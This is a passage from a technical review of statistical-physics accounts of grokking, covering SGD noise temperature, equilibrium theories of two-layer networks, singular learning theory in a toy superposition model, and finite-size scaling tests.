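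This is a serious problem for noise-driven accounts of grokking, because the memorization plateau begins when the network has fitted its training data. With squared error, each gᵢ is the error on example i times the gradient of the output. If training shrinks all the errors by a factor of 100, D shrinks by a factor of 10,000. A barrier with ΔE/T = 5 before the fit would have ΔE/T = 50,000 after it, and the network would never cross it. The noise is stronger further up the slope, where errors are larger, but the weights would first have to climb there. With the usual classification loss, both the loss and the gradient on a well-fitted example are proportional to the probability the network still gives to wrong answers. Cutting the loss by a factor of 1,000 therefore cuts D by a factor of about a million, although D never reaches zero.

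Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, so some of the noise remains. Suppose a single weight w has a target value of 1 and the total loss is ½(w − 1)² + (λ/2)w². The minimum is at w = 1/(1 + λ), which leaves an error of λ/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.01 the error is about 0.01, and errors of that size produce about 1/10,000 of the noise variance that errors of size 1 would. More generally, the weights settle where ∇L = −λw, so the gᵢ are typically of order λ and D is of order λ². In plain SGD, the temperature on a settled plateau should therefore scale roughly as ηλ²/B.

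If the barrier stayed the same, halving λ would raise ΔE/T from 5 to 20 and multiply the average wait by about three million, whereas under drift it would only double the delay. Weight decay also changes the barrier, so the actual difference between the two predictions could be smaller. An explanation based on escape has to include the effects of weight decay on both T and the barrier.

With Adam, T falls more slowly as the noise shrinks, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. When noise dominates the gradients, that size is typically σ/√B in any one direction. The random part of each step is then about η however small σ is, and the steady part is η√B/σ times the average gradient. Comparing these two parts as before gives T ≈ ησ/(2√B), ignoring momentum. Under this rough estimate, a hundredfold drop in σ lowers T by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. T also depends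 less strongly on batch size, so in the Adam runs typical of grokking experiments, the logarithm of an escape time should be linear in √B/η.

Other sources of randomness can persist after the network has fitted the data. These include dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, and the fixed-strength noise that experimenters add in Langevin training.

### Where η/B controls training

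Sampling noise can affect the delay even if it is negligible on the plateau, because it helps determine where the network is when the plateau begins. Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, studied this earlier stage. They trained a perceptron, a single-layer classifier, to reproduce another perceptron's labels, and stopped when it had fitted all P training examples by a margin κ. They write T for η/B but say it is not a thermodynamic quantity, because training ends before the network reaches any thermal equilibrium.

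In this solution, noise increases the weights in directions irrelevant to the rule, to a size proportional to T. The weight along the correct direction then has to grow until it outweighs their contribution on every training example, including those closest to the boundary between the classes. As the number of examples P increases, some lie closer to the boundary, so the final weight size grows as T·P^γ. The exponent γ is 1/(1 + χ), where χ measures how thinly the examples are spread near the boundary.

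This breaks down for large batches. At fixed T, the learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size, and the first step moves the weights by about η = TB. Once B exceeds roughly P^γ, that step is larger than T·P^γ and overrides the effect of the noise. With χ = 1 and P = 8,192, this critical batch size is about 90, up to a constant factor.

| Regime | Where it holds | What sets the final weight size |
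|---|---|---|
| Noise-dominated | η/B well above a threshold proportional to κ, and B below about P^γ | η/B and P |
| First-step-dominated | B above about P^γ, with a large η | η |
| Plain gradient descent | η/B below the threshold | κ, with little effect of η or B |

Sclocchi and Wyart found the same three regimes in a five-hidden-layer network that classified digits as odd or even, and in a convolutional network that separated photographs of animals from other photographs. For the digits, the critical batch size grew as P^0.2 with a small margin and P^0.4 with a large one, so ten times as much data multiplied it by about 1.6 or 2.5. For the photographs with a large margin, stopping training early removed most of the effect of η and B on accuracy.

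Sweeping B at fixed η can therefore move a network from one regime to another, so a plot of delay against B/η can bend even without a barrier. In the noise-dominated regime, more noise may also lengthen the delay, whereas it would speed up escape over a barrier. If doubling T doubles the size of the weights at the moment of fitting, weight decay takes an extra ln 2/(ηλ) steps to shrink them back, or about 700 steps with Power and colleagues' usual settings. This prediction extrapolates from a perceptron that starts with zero weights, so it would need testing on a network that groks.

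*Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (Park, Lucini and Aarts, 2025) uses η/B as the temperature axis of its phase diagram. The other axis is the spread of the starting weights, which corresponds to disorder in a magnetic material. A network with two hidden layers had an ordered phase in which it learned well, a jammed phase in which large starting weights left its neurons saturated, and a paramagnetic phase in which fluctuations prevented learning. These names come from equilibrium magnets, but the paper treats training as a non-equilibrium process, and its phases are types of training behaviour.

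A high η/B can mean a small batch or a large step. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) drew a similar map in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, with the learning rate η on the axis instead of η/B. They derived it for a linear network trained with the exact average gradient, so there was no sampling noise. The map still has a region they call paramagnetic, where steps overshoot the target above η = 1 and diverge above η = 2. A boundary on such a map is evidence of a temperature only if changing B at fixed η also moves the network across it.

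### Fast equilibrium in normalized networks

Even where noise remains, equilibrium matters only if the network can reach it in the time available. The best theoretical argument that it can applies to networks with normalization layers, which rescale internal signals to a standard size. In an idealized network of this kind, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the outputs unchanged, so the outputs depend only on the direction of the weight vector w.

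Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, argued that the product ηλ, the "intrinsic learning rate", then controls the speed of learning. The reason is that the gradient is perpendicular to w and has size G/‖w‖, where G depends only on the direction of w and the minibatch. By Pythagoras, every gradient step lengthens w a little, while weight decay shortens it:

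$$\text{change in } \|w\|^2 \text{ per step} \approx \frac{\eta^2 G^2}{\|w\|^2} - 2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$$

If G is roughly constant, the two terms cancel at ‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ), and the length of w settles in on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. The direction of w has an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖², which settles at √(2ηλ)/G. The temperature for the direction is therefore proportional to √(ηλ)/B, and using η/B would miss the effect of weight decay.

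Experiments by Li, Lyu and Arora suggested that the outputs of normalized networks reach equilibrium in about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. This proposal is known as the Fast Equilibrium Conjecture. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the predicted time is about 1,000 steps. Classical estimates are exponential in 1/√(ηλ), which gives roughly 10¹⁴ steps for the same settings if the unknown constant in the exponent is 1.

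Li, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, proved a version of the conjecture for the stochastic differential equation in the limit of small ηλ. They assume that rescaling the weights does not change the loss, and that the loss's critical points form smooth surfaces with no flat directions except along the surfaces themselves. They also assume that minibatch noise can push the weights in every direction along the surface of minima. The last assumption fails where the network fits every example exactly, because every gᵢ is zero there. A normalized classifier with bounded outputs never reaches exactly zero loss, so the assumption can still hold for it, though the noise is weak.

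The fast and slow estimates are compatible because they describe different equilibria. Within about 1/(ηλ) steps, the distribution of weights settles over the minima in the basin where training started. It takes exponentially long to spread across all basins in their long-run proportions. Li, Wang and Wang describe the early equilibrium as local and temporary, which makes it metastable in the same sense as supercooled water.

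If the memorizing and generalizing solutions of such a network lie in separate basins, the weights can move between them during grokking only by activated escape. If the solutions lie on one connected surface of minima, noise can move the weights from one to the other in about 1/(ηλ) steps. The deterministic drift that Boursier and colleagues describe takes the same number of steps, up to a constant factor, so a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) could come from either the noise or the drift.

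## Two-layer networks sampled at equilibrium

Rubin and colleagues avoid most of the problems with minibatch noise by training on the full data set. They add artificial noise that does meet the conditions for a Boltzmann distribution, wait until the networks settle, and compare them with a calculation. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, is the fullest equilibrium account of grokking. It gives good evidence for a phase transition in this setting, but much weaker evidence about the delay within a single run.

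### Two tasks and a true temperature

In both tasks, a student network learns a fixed rule, the teacher. For the cubic teacher, each input x is a list of d random Gaussian numbers. The answer depends only on z = w*·x, the projection of x onto a hidden direction w* of length 1:

$$y = z + \varepsilon\,(z^3 - 3z)$$

The two terms are uncorrelated, so a network can learn the linear part and miss the cubic part entirely. The student has N neurons and computes f(x) = Σ aᵢ erf(wᵢ·x), where erf is a smooth S-shaped function. Training adjusts both the input weights wᵢ and the output weights aᵢ.

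The other task is addition modulo a prime P. The input is a list of 2P entries, all zero except for two 1s that mark the numbers to add. The neurons square their input instead of applying erf, and the network has one output for each possible answer. The training set contains all P² sums, so there is no separate test set.

The training rule is Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on the full data set with Gaussian noise added at every step:

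$$d\theta = -\nabla\Big(L + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2\Big)\,dt + 2\sigma\,dW$$

Here θ is the vector of all the weights. The noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point, and it doesn't fade when the network fits its data. Setting 2σ equal to √(2T), the noise coefficient of a thermal system at temperature T, gives T = 2σ², so the weights settle into a distribution proportional to exp(−(L + λ‖θ‖²/2)/2σ²).

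If L is the sum of squared errors, this distribution is a Bayesian posterior. The factor exp(−L/2σ²) is the likelihood of the training answers when they contain Gaussian measurement error of variance σ². Weight decay supplies a Gaussian prior that favours small weights.

The noise σ² and the ratio η/B are not interchangeable. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) derives a prior variance of T/λ for the same kind of training. Rubin and colleagues hold the prior fixed while they vary σ², so they have to change weight decay in proportion to the noise. Halving σ² then changes the posterior exactly as including every training example twice would. In an ordinary run with fixed weight decay, halving η/B would also tighten the prior, even if minibatch noise were perfectly thermal.

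### The action of one neuron

The posterior is intractable because it couples every neuron to every other. But when there are many neurons with small output weights, each neuron depends on the others only through the network's average remaining error. The neurons then behave like independent draws from one distribution p(w). Physicists call S = −log p(w) the action. For a single neuron, it acts as a free energy divided by temperature, and its minima are the most probable states.

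The order parameter is the overlap Φ = w·w* between a neuron's input weights and the teacher's direction. A neuron with Φ near 0 ignores the teacher, and one with Φ near 1 or −1 is aligned with it. (The sign is unimportant because the output weight can reverse it.) With the prior from the experiments, the action simplifies to

$$S(\Phi) = d\left[\Phi^2 - \frac{u}{\pi}\,s\,(b - cs)^2\right], \qquad s = \frac{\Phi^2}{1+\Phi^2}$$

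The numbers b and c measure what the network has yet to learn: its remaining error is bz + c(z³ − 3z). The Φ² term comes from the prior and pulls the neuron toward zero overlap. By itself, with d = 150, it would make an overlap of 1 less likely than an overlap of 0 by a factor of e¹⁵⁰. The other term rewards a neuron for reducing the remaining error, and its strength is the effective interaction

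$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4\,d\,N}$$

where n is the number of training examples and σ_a²/N is the prior variance of an output weight. More data or less noise raises u. Widening the network lowers it, because each neuron then contributes less to the output and gains less from aligning.

In the main experiments ε = −0.3, so c is negative, b is positive, and the factor b − cs grows as the neuron aligns. It grows because erf flattens at large inputs, so an aligned neuron supplies both a linear part and a negative cubic part. The benefit of a small overlap is too small to offset its penalty, but the benefit of a large overlap can match it, so a second minimum can form with a barrier between it and the first.

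### Three phases, and droplets without space

When u is small, the action has a single minimum at Φ = 0. The overlaps have a Gaussian distribution around this minimum, which widens smoothly as u grows. Rubin and colleagues call this Gaussian feature learning, because the neurons already respond more strongly along the teacher's direction although none has specialized in it.

At u ≈ 30.2, new minima at roughly Φ = ±1 become as deep as the old one at zero. This begins a mixed phase, in which some neurons are aligned and the others still fluctuate around zero. With still more data or less noise, the minimum at zero becomes negligible and all the neurons are aligned.

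The neurons switch over a range of u because each one that aligns reduces c, the cubic error that favors alignment. If they all switched at once, the error would shrink so much that Φ = 0 would again be the better minimum. Instead, the share of aligned neurons adjusts so that the minima stay equally deep across the range.

Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapour. As the volume shrinks, the pressure rises until liquid is as favourable as vapour. Droplets then form and relieve the pressure, so liquid and vapour coexist over a range of volumes. The share of liquid grows as the volume falls.

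An aligned neuron is a droplet only in this limited sense. It has no surface and therefore no critical size, so the nucleation formulas don't apply. The remaining error acts on all neurons equally, and each neuron has its own barrier to cross, which grows higher with the input dimension d.

A single neuron's overlap jumps from about 0 to about 1, but the cubic part of the network's average output grows continuously from zero as more neurons align. Even in an infinitely large system, a plot of that cubic part against noise would have a kink, not a step, at the start of the mixed phase. Someone who measured only test error could therefore mistake this first-order transition for a continuous one.

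### The experiment with the cubic teacher

Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks, at least four on each of 50 random data sets, for 360,000 passes through the data. The initial sizes were width N = 700, n = 3,000 training examples and input dimension d = 150, which gave 140,000 measured overlaps at each setting. They then repeated the experiment at an eighth, a half and twice this scale. They changed the width and the number of examples in proportion to the scale, changed the input dimension in proportion to the square root of the scale, and adjusted the prior to keep u the same.

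The cubic part of the average output began to approach the teacher's value near σ² = 0.18, and the change became sharper at larger scales. Putting the starting sizes and σ² = 0.18 into the formula for u gives 30.2, which is the predicted critical value. This agreement is only approximate, because the noise levels listed for the experiment are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, which only place the transition between 0.15 and 0.20.

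The distribution of overlaps is a more demanding test. Below the transition in σ², the measured −log p(Φ) had additional minima near ±1, and it matched the calculated action at increasingly rare values of Φ as the networks grew. The change also sharpened with scale, which suggests a transition rather than a crossover, although d, which controls the sharpness, varied only from about 53 to 212.

For these networks, 3,000 examples were also enough, far fewer than an infinitely wide network would need. An infinitely wide network treats all cubic functions of the input alike, and with 150 inputs there are over half a million of them, so it would need about that many examples. Rubin and colleagues attribute the difference to the easily learned linear part, which points the neurons in the direction where the cubic part also lies. They leave to later work a proof that this changes how the amount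 of data needed grows with the number of inputs.

Equilibrium calculations by Göring and colleagues, which build on this theory, also support the general picture. They trained networks of 512 neurons to compute the product of four relevant inputs hidden among 35. After the transition, only 9 neurons were strongly aligned with the task. A simple mean-field theory, in which each neuron responds to the average of the others, predicted roughly when learning would start but greatly underestimated the improvement that followed. The theory matched the measured learning curves once they let the prior variance differ between inputs, so that relevant inputs could have much larger weights.

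*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) likewise finds transitions as the amount of data grows, after which a student aligns some of its weights with the teacher's. In *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), the neurons specialize collectively if the teacher's output weights are equal, but the student learns the strongest features first if they differ. A teacher with many features of different strengths could therefore produce a long series of small transitions that looks gradual. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) also treats Gaussian feature learning and the specialization of single neurons as distinct patterns.

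### Modular addition by calculation

For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues solved the theory's equations numerically for P = 401 and N = 1,000 and trained no networks.

The symmetries of the task make this possible. Adding a constant to either number, or multiplying both by the same nonzero constant, only relabels the answers. As a result, the average output is always a multiple of the correct answer, and a single number |a| gives the fraction still unlearned. A neuron's weights also separate into frequencies, as a sound separates into tones, and each frequency has its own action. At the new minima, the weights follow cosine waves, the form Andrey Gromov had found in trained networks of this type.

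The new minima become competitive with the old one at σ² ≈ 0.227. The mixed phase lasts until σ² ≈ 0.175, below which the old minimum no longer contributes. Over this interval |a| falls from 1 to 0.7, mostly because of the feedback that sustains the mixture. The noise and the error enter the action only through |a|/σ², so the minima can stay equally deep only if |a| falls roughly in proportion to σ², which would bring |a| to 0.77 at the end of the interval.

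Rubin and colleagues describe the 30% fall in error as a manifestation of grokking, but unlike in the usual grokking curve, the accuracy of the average output doesn't change. That output is a positive multiple of the correct answer both before and after the transition, so its largest entry is always the right answer. The multiple is tiny before the transition and larger afterward.

The calculation also needs an unusual form of weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, the action for a given error has no minimum, because the reward for large weights grows faster than the penalty. Rubin and colleagues added a sixth-power penalty, chosen to keep the frequencies separate. They report qualitatively similar results for a more natural sixth-power penalty on the weights themselves.

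### From the transition to grokking

The theory contains no memorizing state. To make the equations solvable, Rubin and colleagues replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which makes training error and test error the same. They acknowledge that this approximation "washes out the generalization phenomena associated with Grokking". A network in the old phase of the cubic task is underfitting rather than memorizing, because it has learned much of the linear part and almost none of the cubic part, on both training and test data.

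In an appendix, Rubin and colleagues report an experiment that comes closer to grokking. They trained 50 networks at each of three widths (2,800, 1,400 and 700) on only 600 examples, for seven million passes, with a stronger cubic part (ε = −1.2). They drove the transition by reducing the width, which quadruples u between the widest and narrowest networks. New minima appeared in the distribution of overlaps as the networks became narrower. At width 700, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply, as in grokking.

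This experiment links delayed generalization to the aligned phase but does not identify the cause of the delay. The widest networks were on the unaligned side of the transition, so they had no aligned state to reach. Any explanation of the delay, including slow drift with no barrier, would therefore predict their difference from the narrower networks. The times at which individual networks dropped would be more informative, because crossing a single barrier would produce a spread in those times about as large as their mean. The appendix plots the individual curves but does not analyse their timing.

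Some later work credits Rubin and colleagues' paper with claims it does not contain. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* lists hysteresis among the paper's findings and calls the competing minima memorization and generalization. Rubin and colleagues did not test for hysteresis by sweeping a setting up and back down, and even if they had, networks trained to equilibrium would not show it.

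Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, write that slow diffusion among solutions with near-zero loss and entropy barriers could keep Langevin training from reaching equilibrium in reasonable time. They still find good support for equilibrium in practice, at least for quantities such as a network's outputs, which settle about as fast as the loss.

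This doesn't hold for every learning problem. In *Marvels and Pitfalls of the Langevin Algorithm in Noisy High-dimensional Inference* (2018), the task is to recover a hidden signal from noisy measurements. A glass transition prevents Langevin dynamics from finding the signal under some conditions where another algorithm succeeds.

This assumption is especially problematic for grokking, because if the aligned phase is the equilibrium state, a network still on the plateau has not reached equilibrium. Ringel and colleagues themselves list grokking among the dynamical properties that the equilibrium treatment does not cover.

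### What a theory of the delay would need

Explaining a delay requires identifying a state that holds the network back and the rate at which the network leaves it. For activated escape, there must be a barrier on the path that training follows, and the waiting time must depend on the noise in the way Ersoy and Wiesner propose. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024) derive the full distribution of grokking times for two simpler models. An equilibrium calculation cannot provide such a distribution.

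The action S(Φ) contains a barrier, but it is low at the sizes tested. A rough solution of the equations for the cubic teacher gives it a height of about 0.01d at the transition, or 1.5 for d = 150. Since S is already divided by temperature, this corresponds to ΔE/T ≈ 1.5. A barrier this low slows a neuron by a factor of only four or five. Its low height would help the networks in the main experiment equilibrate, but the barrier could not explain a long plateau.

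S(Φ) also changes during training, because b and c change as the network learns. Before the network has learned anything, b is 1, which at u = 30.2 makes the point Φ = 0 a peak rather than a minimum. The barrier appears only after the linear part is mostly learned, so a theory of the delay would have to describe how the errors and the overlaps change together over time.

It is also uncertain whether other networks have such a barrier. In the simple theory of Göring and colleagues, the unaligned state becomes unstable at the transition, so a network past the transition could leave that state without a chance fluctuation. For networks trained on modular addition, the order of the transition is unresolved, and Zhang and colleagues argue from their entropy measurements that no barrier exists.

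For the cubic teacher, increasing the input dimension d would directly test whether the barrier controls the delay in alignment. Raising d from 150 to 600 at fixed u, with the other sizes scaled to match, should raise the barrier from about 1.5 to 6. If the barrier controls the delay, a typical neuron should then take roughly 100 times longer to align, not counting any change in the time it needs to move around within its well.

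## A small autoencoder with both Bayesian and training transitions

Rubin and colleagues compared an equilibrium theory with networks at equilibrium, which left open how transitions at equilibrium relate to sudden changes during training. Chen and colleagues studied that relation in a network with 18 parameters. They worked out its main solutions mathematically, sampled the Bayesian posterior for different amounts of data, and trained the same network with SGD. Its training and test losses fall together, so it does not grok, but the same solutions appear in both the Bayesian and the training transitions.

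### Six inputs in two dimensions

The network is a version of the toy model of superposition, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. It is an autoencoder, meaning that it tries to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. Six numbers pass through two hidden ones:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

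W is a 2 × 6 matrix, b contains six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs are as sparse as possible. Only one of the six is nonzero at a time, and its value is random, between 0 and 1.

Each column of W represents one input as an arrow in a plane. Two arrows less than 90° apart can interfere, meaning that activating one input also produces some output for the other. The best arrangements are regular polygons. In the 6-gon, the arrows are 60° apart and 1.32 long, and each bias is −0.62. An input of 1 then produces 1.13 in the correct output, 0.25 in each of the two neighbouring outputs and zero elsewhere.

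In the 5-gon, the arrows are 72° apart and the interference drops to 0.14, but the sixth input has no useful arrow, so the network does not reconstruct it. The 5-gon's loss is 0.069, of which about 0.056 comes from this missing input. The 6-gon's loss is 0.048. A variant called the 5⁺-gon always outputs 1/12, the average value, for the missing input and has a loss of 0.062.

### The learning coefficient

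The learning coefficient measures how much volume surrounds a solution in weight space. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the solution's. As ε shrinks, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\nu}$$

The exponent ν is the local learning coefficient, which the literature writes as λ, the same letter as weight decay. For a single weight with loss w², the values whose loss is within ε of the minimum span an interval of length 2√ε, so ν = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so ν = 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second only by a factor of 10. A lower coefficient therefore means that more nearby settings have almost the same loss.

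For the 5-gon and the 6-gon, ν is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating the whole 6-gon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 of the 18 directions and gives ν = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the three parameters that make up the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and gives ν = 7.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with such redundant parameters, uses ν to approximate the free energy of the posterior around a solution:

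$$F_n \approx nL + \nu \log n + c$$

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the solution's loss. The factor exp(−nL) in the posterior suppresses settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum, so the remaining volume is about V(1/n). This volume is proportional to n^(−ν), and its negative logarithm gives the term ν log n. The constant c includes the prior's penalty on large weights.

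Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another's and a learning coefficient 1 higher, with the same constant. Its advantage in loss is 0.01n and its disadvantage in volume is log n. At n = 300 these are 3 and 5.7, so the simpler solution is about 15 times as probable. The two terms are equal near n = 650. At n = 1,000 they are 10 and 6.9, so the lower-loss solution is about 22 times as probable.

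### The posterior as data grows

The 5-gon and 6-gon differ by 0.0206 in loss and 1.5 in learning coefficient. These two differences alone would put the crossover near n = 445. The 6-gon's larger weights add 2.75 to its free energy under the Gaussian prior, which moves the predicted crossover to n = 601.

Chen and colleagues tested this on ten data sets at each sample size, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Most of the probability moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction.

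The close match depends partly on the constant term, which the theory does not determine and which they estimated from the prior alone. It also depends on a factor of 2, because their printed likelihood uses half the squared error but their loss values use the full squared error. Using half would put the predicted crossover near 1,300 examples, so the sampler presumably used the full squared error. They advise against relying on the formula below 400 examples, where many samples were not close to a known polygon.

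At this transition, the 6-gon replaces the 5-gon as the more probable solution. The two solutions are separate, as in a first-order transition, but the change is gradual in such a small system. The formula gives odds for the 6-gon against the 5-gon of about 1 to 9 at n = 480 and about 10 to 1 at n = 730.

With 4,000 examples, the sampler itself got stuck near the 5⁺-gon. Most chains started there and rarely left, and only one of them reached the 6-gon, although the 6-gon is about 10²² times as probable as the 5⁺-gon according to the formula. The 5⁺-gon was therefore metastable for this sampler, even though the sampler's long-run distribution is exactly the posterior.

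### Training at a fixed sample size

Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples for 225,000 steps, with minibatches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They started the runs near high-loss squares to make transitions easier to observe. About a quarter of the 30 random seeds produced a transition.

In those runs, the loss plateaued at the values of known polygons and dropped quickly between them. One network started near a square with a dead corner, whose output never activates, then moved to a working square and finally to a pentagon. Another 400 runs started from posterior samples at n = 100 and plateaued at the same kinds of solutions.

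At every transition, the loss fell and the estimated learning coefficient rose. For example, the loss fell from 0.104 to 0.069 in the step from square to pentagon. Separate estimates of the coefficient were about 5.8 for the square and 7.7 for the pentagon, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.9 across sampling chains.

The consistent direction of the change across many solutions is better evidence than any one of these differences. The estimator adds noise near the current weights and measures how much the loss rises. For some high-loss squares, the noisy weights moved to a solution with lower loss and the estimate became negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. The estimator also ranked the 5⁺-gon above the 6-gon, although both have a theoretical value of 8.5.

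### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that each transition in training has a Bayesian antecedent. If training moves a network from one solution to another, there should be some sample size at which the posterior moves between the same two solutions. For the step from square to pentagon, they calculate a crossover near 380 examples. They find likely antecedents for all the observed transitions except possibly two between high-loss squares. The antecedents of those two would occur at such small sample sizes that the formula cannot show whether they exist.

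The hypothesis requires less than it may seem to, because a transition in training already lowers the loss, so a crossover exists at large n as long as the learning coefficient rises. Murfet, one of the paper's co-authors, describes this condition as the only real obstruction. The hypothesis is therefore mainly a claim that training moves toward lower loss and higher complexity, and it does not predict how long each plateau lasts.

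A stricter version would also require the transitions to occur in the same order in training as in the posterior. Each transition would then have to reduce the loss by less per unit of added complexity than the one before. The observed sequences fit this pattern, though one pair fits only narrowly.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the hypothesis to reinforcement learning, where regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces the loss. It also predicts that the learning coefficient should rise at transitions in training.

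Even if the hypothesis is true, training is not an equilibrium process. The number of examples stays at 1,000 throughout a run, so the posterior doesn't change while the network moves from one polygon to another. At that sample size, the 6-gon is about 1,700 times as probable as the 5-gon according to the free-energy formula, but Chen and colleagues never saw a network move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon during training. They suggest that a high barrier could separate the two, or that the move is possible but very unlikely at each step.

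The posterior and the training runs can share solutions without having the same dynamics. The gradient is zero at each of these solutions, so gradient descent slows down nearby, and the posterior can concentrate around the same points. The main training runs used a single batch size and learning rate, so they do not show whether minibatch noise or the average gradient moved the network off a plateau.

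Selecting which runs to include can also make training look closer to equilibrium. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of how attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, learn to copy. It notes that training without noise, unlike the posterior, can get stuck in a local minimum. The theory agrees with the trained networks partly because the experiments exclude runs that got stuck.

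### Grokking as a choice between basins

In grokking, the learning coefficient seems to fall instead of rising. The memorizing and generalizing solutions both have a training loss near zero, so the difference in learning coefficient matters more. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that training first reaches a memorizing basin with a high coefficient and later moves to a generalizing basin with a lower one. If the losses are equal and the coefficients differ by 1, the odds in favour of the generalizing basin grow in proportion to n.

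This fits poorly with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Chen and colleagues point out that if the second solution has a lower loss, learning coefficient and constant term, its free energy is lower at every sample size, so there is no crossover. If the losses are equal, a crossover requires the memorizing solution to have the lower constant term. Grokking could therefore be a transition in training with no Bayesian counterpart.

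Cullen and colleagues measured the coefficient while training a two-layer network on addition modulo 53. They used 1,024 hidden neurons that square their input, and averaged over 100 random seeds. After training accuracy had saturated, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved. The estimate uses only training data, but it reflects a change that doesn't appear in training accuracy.

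The total curvature of the loss followed a similar path until the end of grokking, when it began to rise while the learning coefficient kept falling. This suggests that the two quantities measure different properties, although curvature was just as informative during the transition. Averaging over seeds smooths out any jumps in individual runs, so the average curve cannot show whether networks crossed a barrier or drifted.

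Their formulas give the generalizing solution a higher coefficient than the memorizing one, the opposite of what they measured. For a memorizing network with a frozen first layer, the coefficient is at most pK/2, where p is the modulus and K is the number of hidden neurons. For a generalizing network in which both layers can change, it is K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing network's coefficient is at most about 27,000, and the generalizing network's is about 81,000.

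Part of the reason is that the first formula does not count changes to the first layer, so the two values are for different models. A generalizing solution that effectively used fewer neurons would have a lower coefficient, but it would have to use fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 to fall below the upper limit for memorization. Cullen and colleagues found that the final coefficient grew in proportion to K, which is evidence that wider networks do not leave the extra neurons unused. The case for a simpler generalizing basin therefore rests on the measured fall in the coefficient, and Cullen and colleagues caution that its absolute values depend on the sampler's settings.

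*Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) provides similar but less direct evidence of simplification. Its experiments train a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and estimate the complexity of the weights by how easily a short program could reproduce their pattern. This estimate fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalize. It is not the learning coefficient, which the paper makes tractable only in a separate, simpler model.

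Neither result explains when a network leaves the memorizing basin. Cullen and colleagues also leave open the theoretical link between the posterior and SGD. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) offers a possible link by modelling the later stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous landscape whose geometry depends on the learning coefficient. It leaves optimizers such as Adam, which many grokking experiments use, to future work.

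Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, directly tested whether free energy predicts the delay. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53. For the 168 that grokked, he compared the logarithm of the delay with the change in free energy between memorizing and generalizing. The fitted line had the slope he expected but a low R², so the change in free energy explained little of the variation. The paper's definition of this change also conflicts with the sign the paper gives it, so even the direction of the relationship is hard to interpret. A similar test on 60 toy models of superposition was inconclusive because the slope changed sign depending on the method used to detect transitions.

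A weak relationship would not rule out activated escape, because escape time depends on the barrier's height, not on the overall drop in free energy. Lakkapragada did not measure the barriers and lists a method for estimating them as future work.

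## A finite-size test on modular addition

Rubin and colleagues calculated a transition for modular addition but trained no networks on it. Bi and colleagues trained nearly 10,000 transformers on the task to test whether generalization appears at a phase transition as the training fraction grows. They found several signs of such a transition, but they measured every network within 40,000 steps, so the boundary they found could also mark where generalization becomes too slow to observe.

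### Why one steep curve is not enough

A true transition exists only in the limit of infinite size, so evidence for one has to come from how a curve changes as the system grows rather than from its steepness at one size. Physicists call the study of this change finite-size scaling.

Suppose 100 small magnets can each point up or down, in a field that favours up by an energy xT per magnet. If rigid links force them all to point the same way, the average share pointing up is 1/(1 + e^(−100x)). Unlinked magnets would give the same curve if each were 100 times as sensitive to the field. With 400 magnets, the curve for linked magnets becomes four times as steep, while the curve for unlinked magnets doesn't change.

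The fluctuations also differ. At x = 0, the linked magnets are either all up or all down, so the share pointing up has a variance of 1/4 at any size. For N unlinked magnets, the variance is 1/(4N). The susceptibility is N times the variance, so it grows as N/4 in the linked system but stays at 1/4 in the unlinked one.

The Binder cumulant measures the shape of the fluctuations:

$$U_4 = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\,\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

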